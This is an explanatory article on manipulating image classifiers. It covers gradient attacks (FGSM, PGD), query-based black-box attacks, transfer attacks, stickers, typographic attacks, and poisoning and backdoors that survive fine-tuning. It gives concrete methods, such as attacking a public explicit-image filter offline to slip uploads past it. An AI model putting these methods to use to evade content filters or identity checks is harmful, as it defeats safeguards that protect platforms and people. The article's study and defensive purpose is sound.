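# Manipulating the outputs of image classifiers, and how often public classifiers fail robustness tests

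## What an image classifier outputs and what counts as manipulating it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more labels from a list, each with a score. The developer usually fixes the list before training the program, but some newer models accept any labels the user types in. Websites use classifiers to keep explicit photographs off their pages, identity services use them to compare an applicant's face with a driving licence, and security firms use them to find web pages that imitate a company's login screen. People and programs often act on the label without checking the picture, so anyone who can manipulate the label can influence what they do.

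The study of such steering is older than today's image models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It dates an effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this taxonomy.

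### From pixels to a label, and from a label to an action

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Google's *vit-base-patch16-224*, a widely copied example, takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each image consists of 150,528 numbers. The model cuts the grid into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that mix information between patches. The last of these layers produces one list that represents the whole picture. For each of 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to household objects, a final linear layer multiplies the entries of that list by weights fixed in training and adds up the results. The 1,000 raw scores this produces, called logits, can be negative and have no natural unit.

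The softmax function converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the raw score of label i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all labels. Take an invented classifier with three labels and a photograph of a cat, and suppose that a slight alteration of the photograph moves two of the raw scores by 0.3 each:

| Label | Raw score before | Probability before | Raw score after | Probability after |
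|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 55% | 1.7 | 41% |
| fox | 1.6 | 37% | 1.9 | 50% |
| dog | 0.1 | 8% | 0.1 | 8% |

The classifier now returns "fox". Only the gap between the two leading scores mattered. The cat had led by 0.4, and the label changed as soon as the fox's score passed the cat's. The percentages are also relative to the available classes, so the softmax would divide 100% among cat, fox and dog even for a photograph of a teapot.

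A classifier's scores have no effect until someone applies a rule to them. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest score. An operator who filters uploads may instead set a threshold, such as blocking any picture whose probability of being explicit is 0.80 or more. With two labels, a gap of 1.8 between the raw scores gives "explicit" a probability of 0.86, so the filter blocks the picture. If an uploader narrows the gap to 1.05, the probability falls to 0.74 and the filter allows the picture online, even though "explicit" is still the top label.

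### Public classifiers

A public classifier, also called an off-the-shelf classifier, is one whose trained weights anyone can download and use as they are. The main place to find them is Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and individuals publish models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, including models for text, sound and other data as well as images. About half of the models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A survey that samples models evenly from the site would therefore describe quite a different population from one that weights them by use.

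Some people run a public classifier unchanged. Google offers the model described above for direct use, with the few lines of code needed to load it and run it on a picture. Microsoft's Azure catalogue also offers a version of this classifier, derived from the one in timm, a library of image models. Ross Wightman, who maintains timm, had converted the original weights from one programming framework to another.

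Others fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on their own pictures. Google's *vit-large-patch16-224-in21k* is mainly used as a starting point for this. The developer adds a new linear layer on top of the pre-trained network and trains it on labelled images. Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, a public filter for explicit pictures, is based on a smaller Google model from the same family. Replicate, a company that runs models on its own servers for customers, hosts a copy of the Falconsai filter that had been run 154.8 million times by September 2026, according to its counter. The count doesn't show how many of those runs affected a decision, but it suggests that people use such models well outside research.

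### Goal, knowledge and access

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Interfering with labels is an integrity violation, which Vassilev and colleagues define as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that fit the adversary's objective. Availability attacks keep other users from getting timely answers, and privacy attacks extract restricted information such as training data.

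Output manipulation is a slightly wider term for any deliberate interference that makes the delivered label or score serve the attacker's purpose. It includes breaking into a server and rewriting the label after the classifier has computed it. Such a break-in exploits nothing specific to machine learning, and NIST leaves it to ordinary cybersecurity, but the false label still misleads its recipient.

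In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, while in a targeted attack they want a specific one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, contrast getting a cat picture labeled as anything except "cat" with getting it labeled "dog". The two kinds of attack are the same if the classifier has only two labels. An attacker may also want to lower the confidence score, which would work against the upload filter above. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this goal and says that the research literature had not explored it.

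The second difference is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most submit images and see the outputs. In the cat example, a black-box attacker who sees the scores can tell that an alteration has shrunk the gap from 0.4 to 0.3 and is worth pursuing, while one who sees only the label "cat" can't tell whether an alteration is helping until the label changes. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.

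Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" in two slightly different ways. Their general definition includes knowledge of the training data, so someone who has downloaded a public classifier without its training images would be a gray-box attacker. Their chapter on evasion attacks, which change only the input to a finished model, requires only knowledge of the architecture and weights. The second definition is the practical one, because an attacker needs the architecture and weights to compute how the scores respond to a change in the picture. By that definition, anyone attacking a website that runs a public classifier is a white-box attacker if they can find out which model it is.

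An attacker's access to a system is separate from his knowledge of it. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over the training data, the model, the source code and the input at the time of use, as well as permission to send queries. An evasion attack needs only control over the input. Planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears, requires access to the model or its training beforehand. The degree of control over the input also varies. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines. A user who uploads a file controls every pixel until the website resizes the image. A person in front of a camera controls their face and perhaps the lighting, but not how the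 camera records them.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model misclassifies it while a person would still label it correctly. Usage varies here too. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an innocent picture. The narrower definition is easier to test, because the tester can start from a picture with a known label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, write the condition for success roughly as follows:

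argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in Δ

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and δ is the list of changes, one for each number. The function f returns the scores, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. Δ is the set of changes that the test allows. Usually it contains every δ of size at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Size needs a definition, which mathematicians call a norm. Two are common:

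- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change anywhere in the picture: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every value at once, each by no more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures, if one treats each as a point in space: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). A budget in this norm limits the total, and the attacker may spread it thinly or spend it in a few places.

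Test software usually rescales pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. A budget of ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm allows each colour value to rise or fall by up to 4 steps on the original scale, about 1.6% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 8 steps, or about 3.1%. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet, the large collection of photographs behind the 1,000 categories mentioned above, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small pictures.

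An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also used for the CIFAR pictures, which have 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values. This budget allows a change of a little over 2 steps in every value at once, or of 127 steps in a single value. Budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 therefore allow different kinds of changes, and a result obtained under one does not carry over to the other.

The literature set these limits low enough that the true label should stay the same, so testers don't have to ask people to check every altered picture. Real attackers have no reason to respect them. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises the broadcast. His viewers will accept a cropped or re-filmed picture as long as they can follow the fight. Norms are a poor measure of how much such changes matter to viewers. No viewer notices when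 a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but the values change by 255 steps wherever a black edge meets a white background. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier that fails under a limit of 4/255 is certainly fragile, but it may still fail on a cropped picture even if it passes that test.

### Accident, forgery and two borderline cases

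Classifiers also make mistakes on images that nobody has manipulated. A model may mistake a cat for a fox in an unaltered image, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy from their taxonomy. Blur, fog, sensor noise and poor contrast count as common corruptions: they degrade the picture, often visibly, but nobody chose them to produce a particular answer. The pixels alone do not always show whether a change was accidental or deliberate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from real-world evidence that attackers mostly use simple tactics, which in one of its cases, as NIST retells it, included cropping and blurring. A blurred logo may come from a cheap scanner or from a fraudster, and it counts as manipulation only if somebody blurred it to influence the label.

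Whether a forged picture counts as manipulating a classifier depends on the classifier's task. Suppose someone pastes floodwater into a photograph of a dry street and a classifier returns "flood". The label describes what the picture shows, so the forgery deceives viewers directly, but no one has manipulated the classifier. If the classifier's task were to tell genuine photographs from edited ones, "genuine" would be a wrong answer, and a forger who had worked to obtain it would have manipulated the output.

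A person who wears a surgical mask against infection is not attacking a face-recognition system, even if it fails to match their face. Wearing a mask of another person's face to claim that person's benefits is output manipulation, because the interference is deliberate and the answer "same person" serves the wearer. It is also an evasion attack, because the wearer changes only the input. NIST also classes masks as evasion, listing them among the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020. It is less clear whether the masked face is an adversarial example in the narrow sense. It is one if a human clerk would have seen through the mask. A mask good enough to fool the clerk meets only the broader definition of Gilmer and colleagues. They note that the wearer's own face matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it before the disguise went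 on. Without a starting image, the change to the input can't be measured, so no perturbation budget applies.

The cropped logo comes from phishing, in which a fraudster copies a company's login page to collect passwords. Some detectors look for a known logo on the page and raise an alarm if the web address does not belong to that company. A fraudster who trims the logo until the detector misses it, while customers still recognise it, has made an adversarial example by the narrow definition, even though the change far exceeds a budget of 8/255. The same crop would only be an error if a web designer made it to fit a banner. Logos can be manipulated in other ways too. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tests flipped, recoloured, stretched and replaced logos, and shows manipulated samples found on real phishing pages.

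Replacement is an awkward case because it can succeed against a detector without causing any error in the logo classifier inside it. In one sample, the login form still reads "YouTube" but the logo is Raiffeisen Bank's. A classifier that returns "Raiffeisen Bank" has labelled the logo correctly, just as the other classifier correctly labelled the false flood. If the detector as a whole then passes the page as harmless, it makes the error the fraudster intended.

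## How an image is altered so that the classifier changes its answer

A fraudster can use trial and error to find a logo crop that changes the classifier's answer. In 2013, two research groups showed that an attacker who knows a model's internals can instead calculate how to alter the image.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. On ImageNet the changes could be too small to see. Networks with a different architecture or different training images also misclassified many of the altered images.

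In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked a recogniser of handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attack lowers the detector's "malicious" score in small steps and moves the sample back whenever it gets too far from the original. They thought it unwise to stop as soon as the label changes, because a defender could then restore the correct label by shifting the threshold slightly.

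### Following the gradient

Both groups used the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how a model's output responds to a small change in each input value. Attacks on image classifiers usually take the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the cat example above, the alteration raised the loss from 0.60 to 0.89.

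During training, developers use backpropagation to compute gradients, then adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker uses the same algorithm but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Anyone with the weights and ordinary training software can therefore attack the model.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

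x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss for picture x with correct label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the picture. The attacker runs the picture through the network once to get the loss, then works backwards to get one slope for every colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so values with a positive slope go up by ε and those with a negative slope go down by ε. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 almost always becomes either 124 or 116. The attacker can ignore how steep the slopes are because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change. Once one value has moved by ε, the others can move just as far without increasing the norm, and even a value with a tiny slope helps raise the loss a little.

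Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger shift of 0.25, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. People can still read these digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper.

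A single step relies on slopes that hold only at the original picture. As the picture changes, so do the slopes, and some of the moves may turn out to be mistakes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient again before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

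xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the picture to the nearest point within the budget. In the ℓ∞ norm this just means cutting off whatever exceeds the limit. Take the red value of 120 again, with a budget of 4 and steps of 3. The first step raises it to 123. The second would raise it to 126, so the projection sets it to 124. If the slope has changed direction by then, the third step lowers it to 121. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and steps downhill.

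PGD can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, since the loss may have many peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues therefore started it from many random points around the same picture. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. They used 100,000 starting points for each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses for each picture were similar. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, although they could not rule out a few isolated ones.

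The projection has to happen after every step of the attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, and a cap on the change to any single value. When they enforced the cap after every step, the attack success rate was up to 88 percentage points higher than when they trimmed the result only at the end. Trimming at the end removes part of the change, and the attacker can no longer make up for the loss elsewhere in the image.

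### Why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack

A linear model shows how changes of 1.6% can overturn a label. Suppose that the cat's lead over the fox is a weighted sum of all 150,528 colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose also that every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 4/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the lead by only 0.0000157, but all of them push in the same direction:

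150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

The cat class led by 0.4, so this is almost six times the change the attacker needs. Even a budget of 1/255 would be enough, since it moves the lead by 0.59.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down. The picture changes by exactly as much in the ℓ∞ norm, and in the ℓ2 norm too, but about half of the changes now help the cat and nearly cancel the others. The average effect is zero. The typical effect, measured as a standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of values:

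√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

| Picture | Colour values | Aligned changes | Random signs (typical) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.048 | 0.0009 | 55 |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.36 | 0.006 | 388 |

If the weights are all equal in size, the ratio is the square root of the number of values, regardless of the budget or how large the weights are. If half of the weights were zero, the ratio for the larger picture would fall to 274. The growth of the aligned effect from 0.048 to 2.36 also assumes that models for larger pictures have weights just as large, which need not be true.

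Stronger random noise can't make up the difference. Even if each value moved by its full range, from 0 to 1, random signs would typically shift the lead by only 0.39. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test by a wide margin and still fail under an attack that nobody can see.

Real networks show the same contrast. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that heavy random noise left 51% of the digits correctly classified, while far smaller calculated changes left none. Training on random noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues report that one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Similar networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

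### Searching without the weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can't run backpropagation. But if the service returns scores, the attacker can try changes to the image and keep those that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) do this with a surprisingly simple method in *Square Attack*.

The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts the colours up or down at random by the full budget, ε. Next he picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel to either ε above or ε below the original across the whole square, again at random. He submits the picture and reads the scores. If the correct label's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, he keeps the square; otherwise he discards it. He then tries another. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares start at about 50 pixels a side and get smaller on a fixed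 schedule. The search ends when the label changes or the attacker runs out of queries.

The shape matters because the networks in this test first process a picture with small square filters. A compact block of uniform colour change completely fills many of these filters, while scattered changes mostly fill only part of each. Changing the answer of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, took an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of changed pixels in random places.

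Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures on each of three networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture:

| Network | Average queries | Median queries | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

A median of 1 means that the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures. The query counts include only successful attacks. The budget is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so an attacker who kept to that limit would need more queries. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the averages rose to 1,100, 616 and 377.

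Access to a network's weights does not always help an attacker. Some networks have gradients that are little use for finding adversarial examples, even when such examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, a norm it had not been trained to resist. The network still classified 36.0% of the digits correctly after PGD from 100 random starting points, but only 2.4% after a single run of the Square Attack, which does not use the weights. This is one reason the Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness.

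Many services return only a label. The attacker then works at the decision boundary, where the label switches and even a tiny change can produce a different answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from a picture that the model already gets wrong, however ugly it looks. As *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it, the attacker can make one by adding random noise to the original until the label changes. Each round then has three parts:

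1. The attacker mixes the wrong picture with the original and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label switches. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.
2. He submits many slightly different copies of the boundary picture, each shifted in a random direction. He adds up the directions that gave a wrong label, subtracts those that gave the correct one, and divides by the number of copies. The result approximates the direction of the gradient.
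3. He takes a step in that direction, which carries the picture further into wrong-label territory. This leaves room to mix in more of the original in the next round.

The picture looks more and more like the original, while its label stays wrong. An earlier method, the Boundary Attack, also moved along the boundary but discarded every random shift that led back to the correct label. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses the information from those shifts, so it needs fewer queries. *Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump produced smaller changes than the Boundary Attack and succeeded more often.

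Query counts matter because services charge for requests and limit how many a user may send. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take little more than half a minute at that rate. Such a limit mainly hinders people who want to alter very large numbers of pictures. A service may do better to look for long runs of nearly identical pictures, a possible defence that Chen and colleagues mention.

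### Attacks computed on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids most or all queries to the target by computing an adversarial example on a different model and submitting only the finished picture. Biggio and colleagues proposed this in 2013 for attackers who don't know the target's weights. The attacker collects similar data, labels it with the target's own answers if possible, and trains a surrogate model on it. Other attackers don't query the target for labels and instead attack several models at once, in the hope that a picture that fools all of them will also fool the target.

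Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 46% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack on its own weights and 64% under transfer attacks. In MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples computed on a model of the same kind, but only 40.9% of those computed on a version trained on adversarial examples. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, the success of a transfer attack depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

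An attacker may not need a surrogate if the classifier is public. If a website runs Falconsai's filter unchanged, anyone who finds this out can download the same weights, run PGD on their own computer for as long as they like, and upload a single picture. The website receives no suspicious series of queries, and its rate limit has no effect. The operator can decline to name the model, but the attacker may be able to identify it by submitting a few ordinary pictures and comparing the scores with those of likely candidates. The attacker is then uncertain only about how the website resizes or compresses uploads before classifying them.

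Fine-tuning offers more protection, though it's hard to say how much. The attacker doesn't know the new final layer and may not know its labels. But the earlier layers come from the public model and may have changed little, so an alteration that disturbs them could still work after fine-tuning, whatever the new labels are. Ban and Dong (2022) tested this in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* by computing perturbations on a pre-trained model alone, increasing the activity in its early layers. These perturbations also misled classifiers fine-tuned from that model for other tasks.

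More recent evidence is limited. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three public ImageNet networks on small images and then attacked the fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning did not make them safe. PGD reduced the fine-tuned ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to as little as 23%. But they ran the attacks directly on the fine-tuned networks, with budgets of up to 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attack on the public original would also fool the fine-tuned version. Some of the numbers are also doubtful. DenseNet121's reported accuracies under FGSM and under random noise are identical to two decimal places on two of the four data sets.

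### Reusable perturbations, stickers and written words

In the attacks described so far, the attacker computes a new change for each picture. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most pictures. To find one, the attacker adjusts the same pattern on one sample picture after another until it works on most of them. Anyone who has the pattern can then add it to a new picture without further computation. The patterns also worked across different network architectures, so attackers can use them in transfer attacks.

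In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) let the change be visible but confined it to a small part of the picture, where they allowed any colours. This produced a conspicuous round sticker that anyone could print. With the sticker beside a banana, a classifier returned "toaster". Like the cropped logo, the sticker changes the image far more than the usual limits allow, but a person still sees a banana.

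A printed pattern must work through a camera, so the attacker no longer controls the exact pixel values the model receives, which vary with distance, angle and lighting. In one remedy, called expectation over transformation, the attacker makes many copies of the picture at each step, randomly changes their rotation, scale and brightness, and follows the average gradient over all of them. This favors patterns that work under most conditions over those that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

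Vassilev and colleagues describe several physical attacks. Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues misled a road-sign classifier under varying conditions by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Object detectors, which look for objects anywhere in a scene, are harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to mislead the detector across many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once, but the ShapeShifter attack succeeded in fooling one.

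Some newer classifiers can be fooled with only pen and paper. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP computes how well the picture matches each label the user has typed in. Many pictures on the internet contain writing that also appears in their captions, so CLIP learned to treat written words as strong evidence of what a picture shows. For *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. The attacker needs no gradients or queries, only a guess at the labels the operator is likely to use.

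### Why adversarial examples exist

When Szegedy and colleagues published their results, researchers suspected that deep networks behaved erratically in regions with no training examples. Biggio and colleagues had a similar concern about their own attack. Training puts few constraints on a classifier's score in such regions, so an attacker who follows the gradient into one can't be sure what a second model would do there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that steers the attack towards regions with many genuine, harmless samples.

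Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes this as a sharp break from the emerging view, which blamed non-linearity. Modern networks consist largely of components that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such components are easier to train. Small aligned changes can therefore add up in a deep network much as they do in the worked example.

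The success of FGSM is the main evidence for this account. It relies on the slopes at the original picture still roughly holding at a distance of ε, so it should rarely work if networks were wildly irregular. Truly linear models are also vulnerable. A logistic regression that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten threes and sevens got 99% wrong under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues found that RBF networks, strongly non-linear models whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, were much less vulnerable. The results of Shirian and colleagues also fit this account. They capped the change to any single colour value at 32/255 or less across 18 combinations of attack, data set and undefended model. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, so they can generally work through many small changes instead of a few large ones.

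Linearity is only an approximation, however. A linear function would have a single best direction in which to change the picture, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate loss peaks around the same picture, in directions almost at right angles to one another. Some successful perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original picture, and the match with that gradient got worse as the perturbations grew. Linearity also doesn't explain why training arrives at vulnerable weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn one.

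*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why changes people don't notice can alter a classifier's answer. Pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. Training rewards whatever improves accuracy, so a classifier learns these patterns along with features like ears and whiskers. An attacker can then make it label a cat as a fox by adding a fox's faint patterns to the picture, without changing the features people look at.

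"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers picked a random label for each ordinary training picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier returned that label, and stored it under the new label. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with a cat filed under "ship" and a dog under "truck". The researchers then trained a new classifier on only these pictures, and it did far better than chance on unaltered pictures with their proper labels. If the alterations had merely exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second could not have learned anything about real ships and trucks from them.

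This account also explains why attacks transfer, because models that learn from similar pictures pick up the same faint patterns. It doesn't cover every case, since some adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of a single model. Nakkiran (2019), in a published reply called *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others and taught a new classifier nothing useful. The feature explanation is also compatible with the linear one. The features determine which changes point towards "fox", and linearity explains why many tiny changes in that direction are enough.

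## Changing the output through training data, model files or the returned result

The attacks described so far require the attacker to alter the picture. An attacker who can change the training data, the model file or the returned label may not need to alter the picture, or may only need to add a small mark chosen in advance. An ordinary robustness test won't reveal this kind of interference, because it measures how often the finished model mislabels pictures that the tester has altered.

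### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something false. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, describes an attacker who breaks into the data store or bribes the people who label the examples. Crude poisoning is easy to notice. In one experiment on jointly trained models, an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a chosen class with a 99% success rate, but anyone who tested the model on ordinary pictures of that class would have seen the problem.

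A backdoor avoids this by making the false label depend on a trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the earliest demonstrations. In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on held-out test pictures. The user also fixes the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and has to build the detector into the ordinary weights.

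They first attacked a network that reads the handwritten digits of MNIST. They copied some of the training pictures, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where real digits are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. Then they trained the network on the original pictures and the altered copies. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the original pictures, so the user would have noticed nothing unusual when testing it. With the pixel present, the network returned the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

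Gu and colleagues next poisoned a detector of US traffic signs so that it would take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. As triggers they used pictures about the size of a Post-it note, which they pasted onto the signs in the training images:

| Trigger | Stop signs labelled "speed limit" | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
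| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor was less well hidden than the averages suggest, since the network with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs. A user could have noticed this by comparing its accuracy on each class with that of a network without the backdoor, but someone who outsources the training probably doesn't have one.

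### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor can still reduce a classifier's accuracy after fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues turned a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs into a classifier of Swedish signs. They kept the earlier layers, which extract visual features, and trained new final layers on clean Swedish pictures. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network built from a US classifier without the backdoor. When the trigger was added to the signs, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the second's to 70.2%.

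Some neurons in the last unchanged layer fired only when the trigger was present, both before and after the retraining. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The attacker could not choose which Swedish label the classifier would wrongly return, because the new final layers had been trained without the trigger.

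Retraining every layer is a harder obstacle. The success rate of one older attack, called Latent, fell from 99% to 0% when the user did so. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed an attack for this case. The attacker publishes a pre-trained encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and prepares it in three steps:

1. He collects pictures for the task he expects the victim to have and fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on them, in imitation of the victim. He then uses projected gradient descent to find a pattern, limited in the ℓ∞ norm, that makes these copies return his chosen label but has no such effect on the original.
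2. He trains the encoder on the expected task and on the trigger at the same time, while keeping its weights and answers close to those of the original.
3. He trains it further to suppress the backdoor. The loss penalises the model whenever the chosen label's raw score, on a picture with the trigger, is not at least 2.0 below that of the leading alternative.

The victim downloads this encoder and fine-tunes it on clean pictures, which reactivates the backdoor. Fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate by an average of 57 percentage points, so even someone who knew the trigger could see little of its effect in the published file. Jin and colleagues found that learning the ordinary task and the trigger together in step 2 was critical to the attack.

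In one experiment, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial and satellite pictures. The victim's ResNet-50 classified 89% of clean pictures correctly, but the trigger made it classify 87% of the pictures of other scenes as "parking lot". In another, the victim's network classified tissue images as showing a tumour or not, and the attacker wanted them labelled "no tumor". The images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate was 92% by the usual count, which includes images that showed no tumour, but 72% when counting only tumour images whose label the trigger changed. For the Latent attack, the same change in counting lowers the success rate from 57% to 2%.

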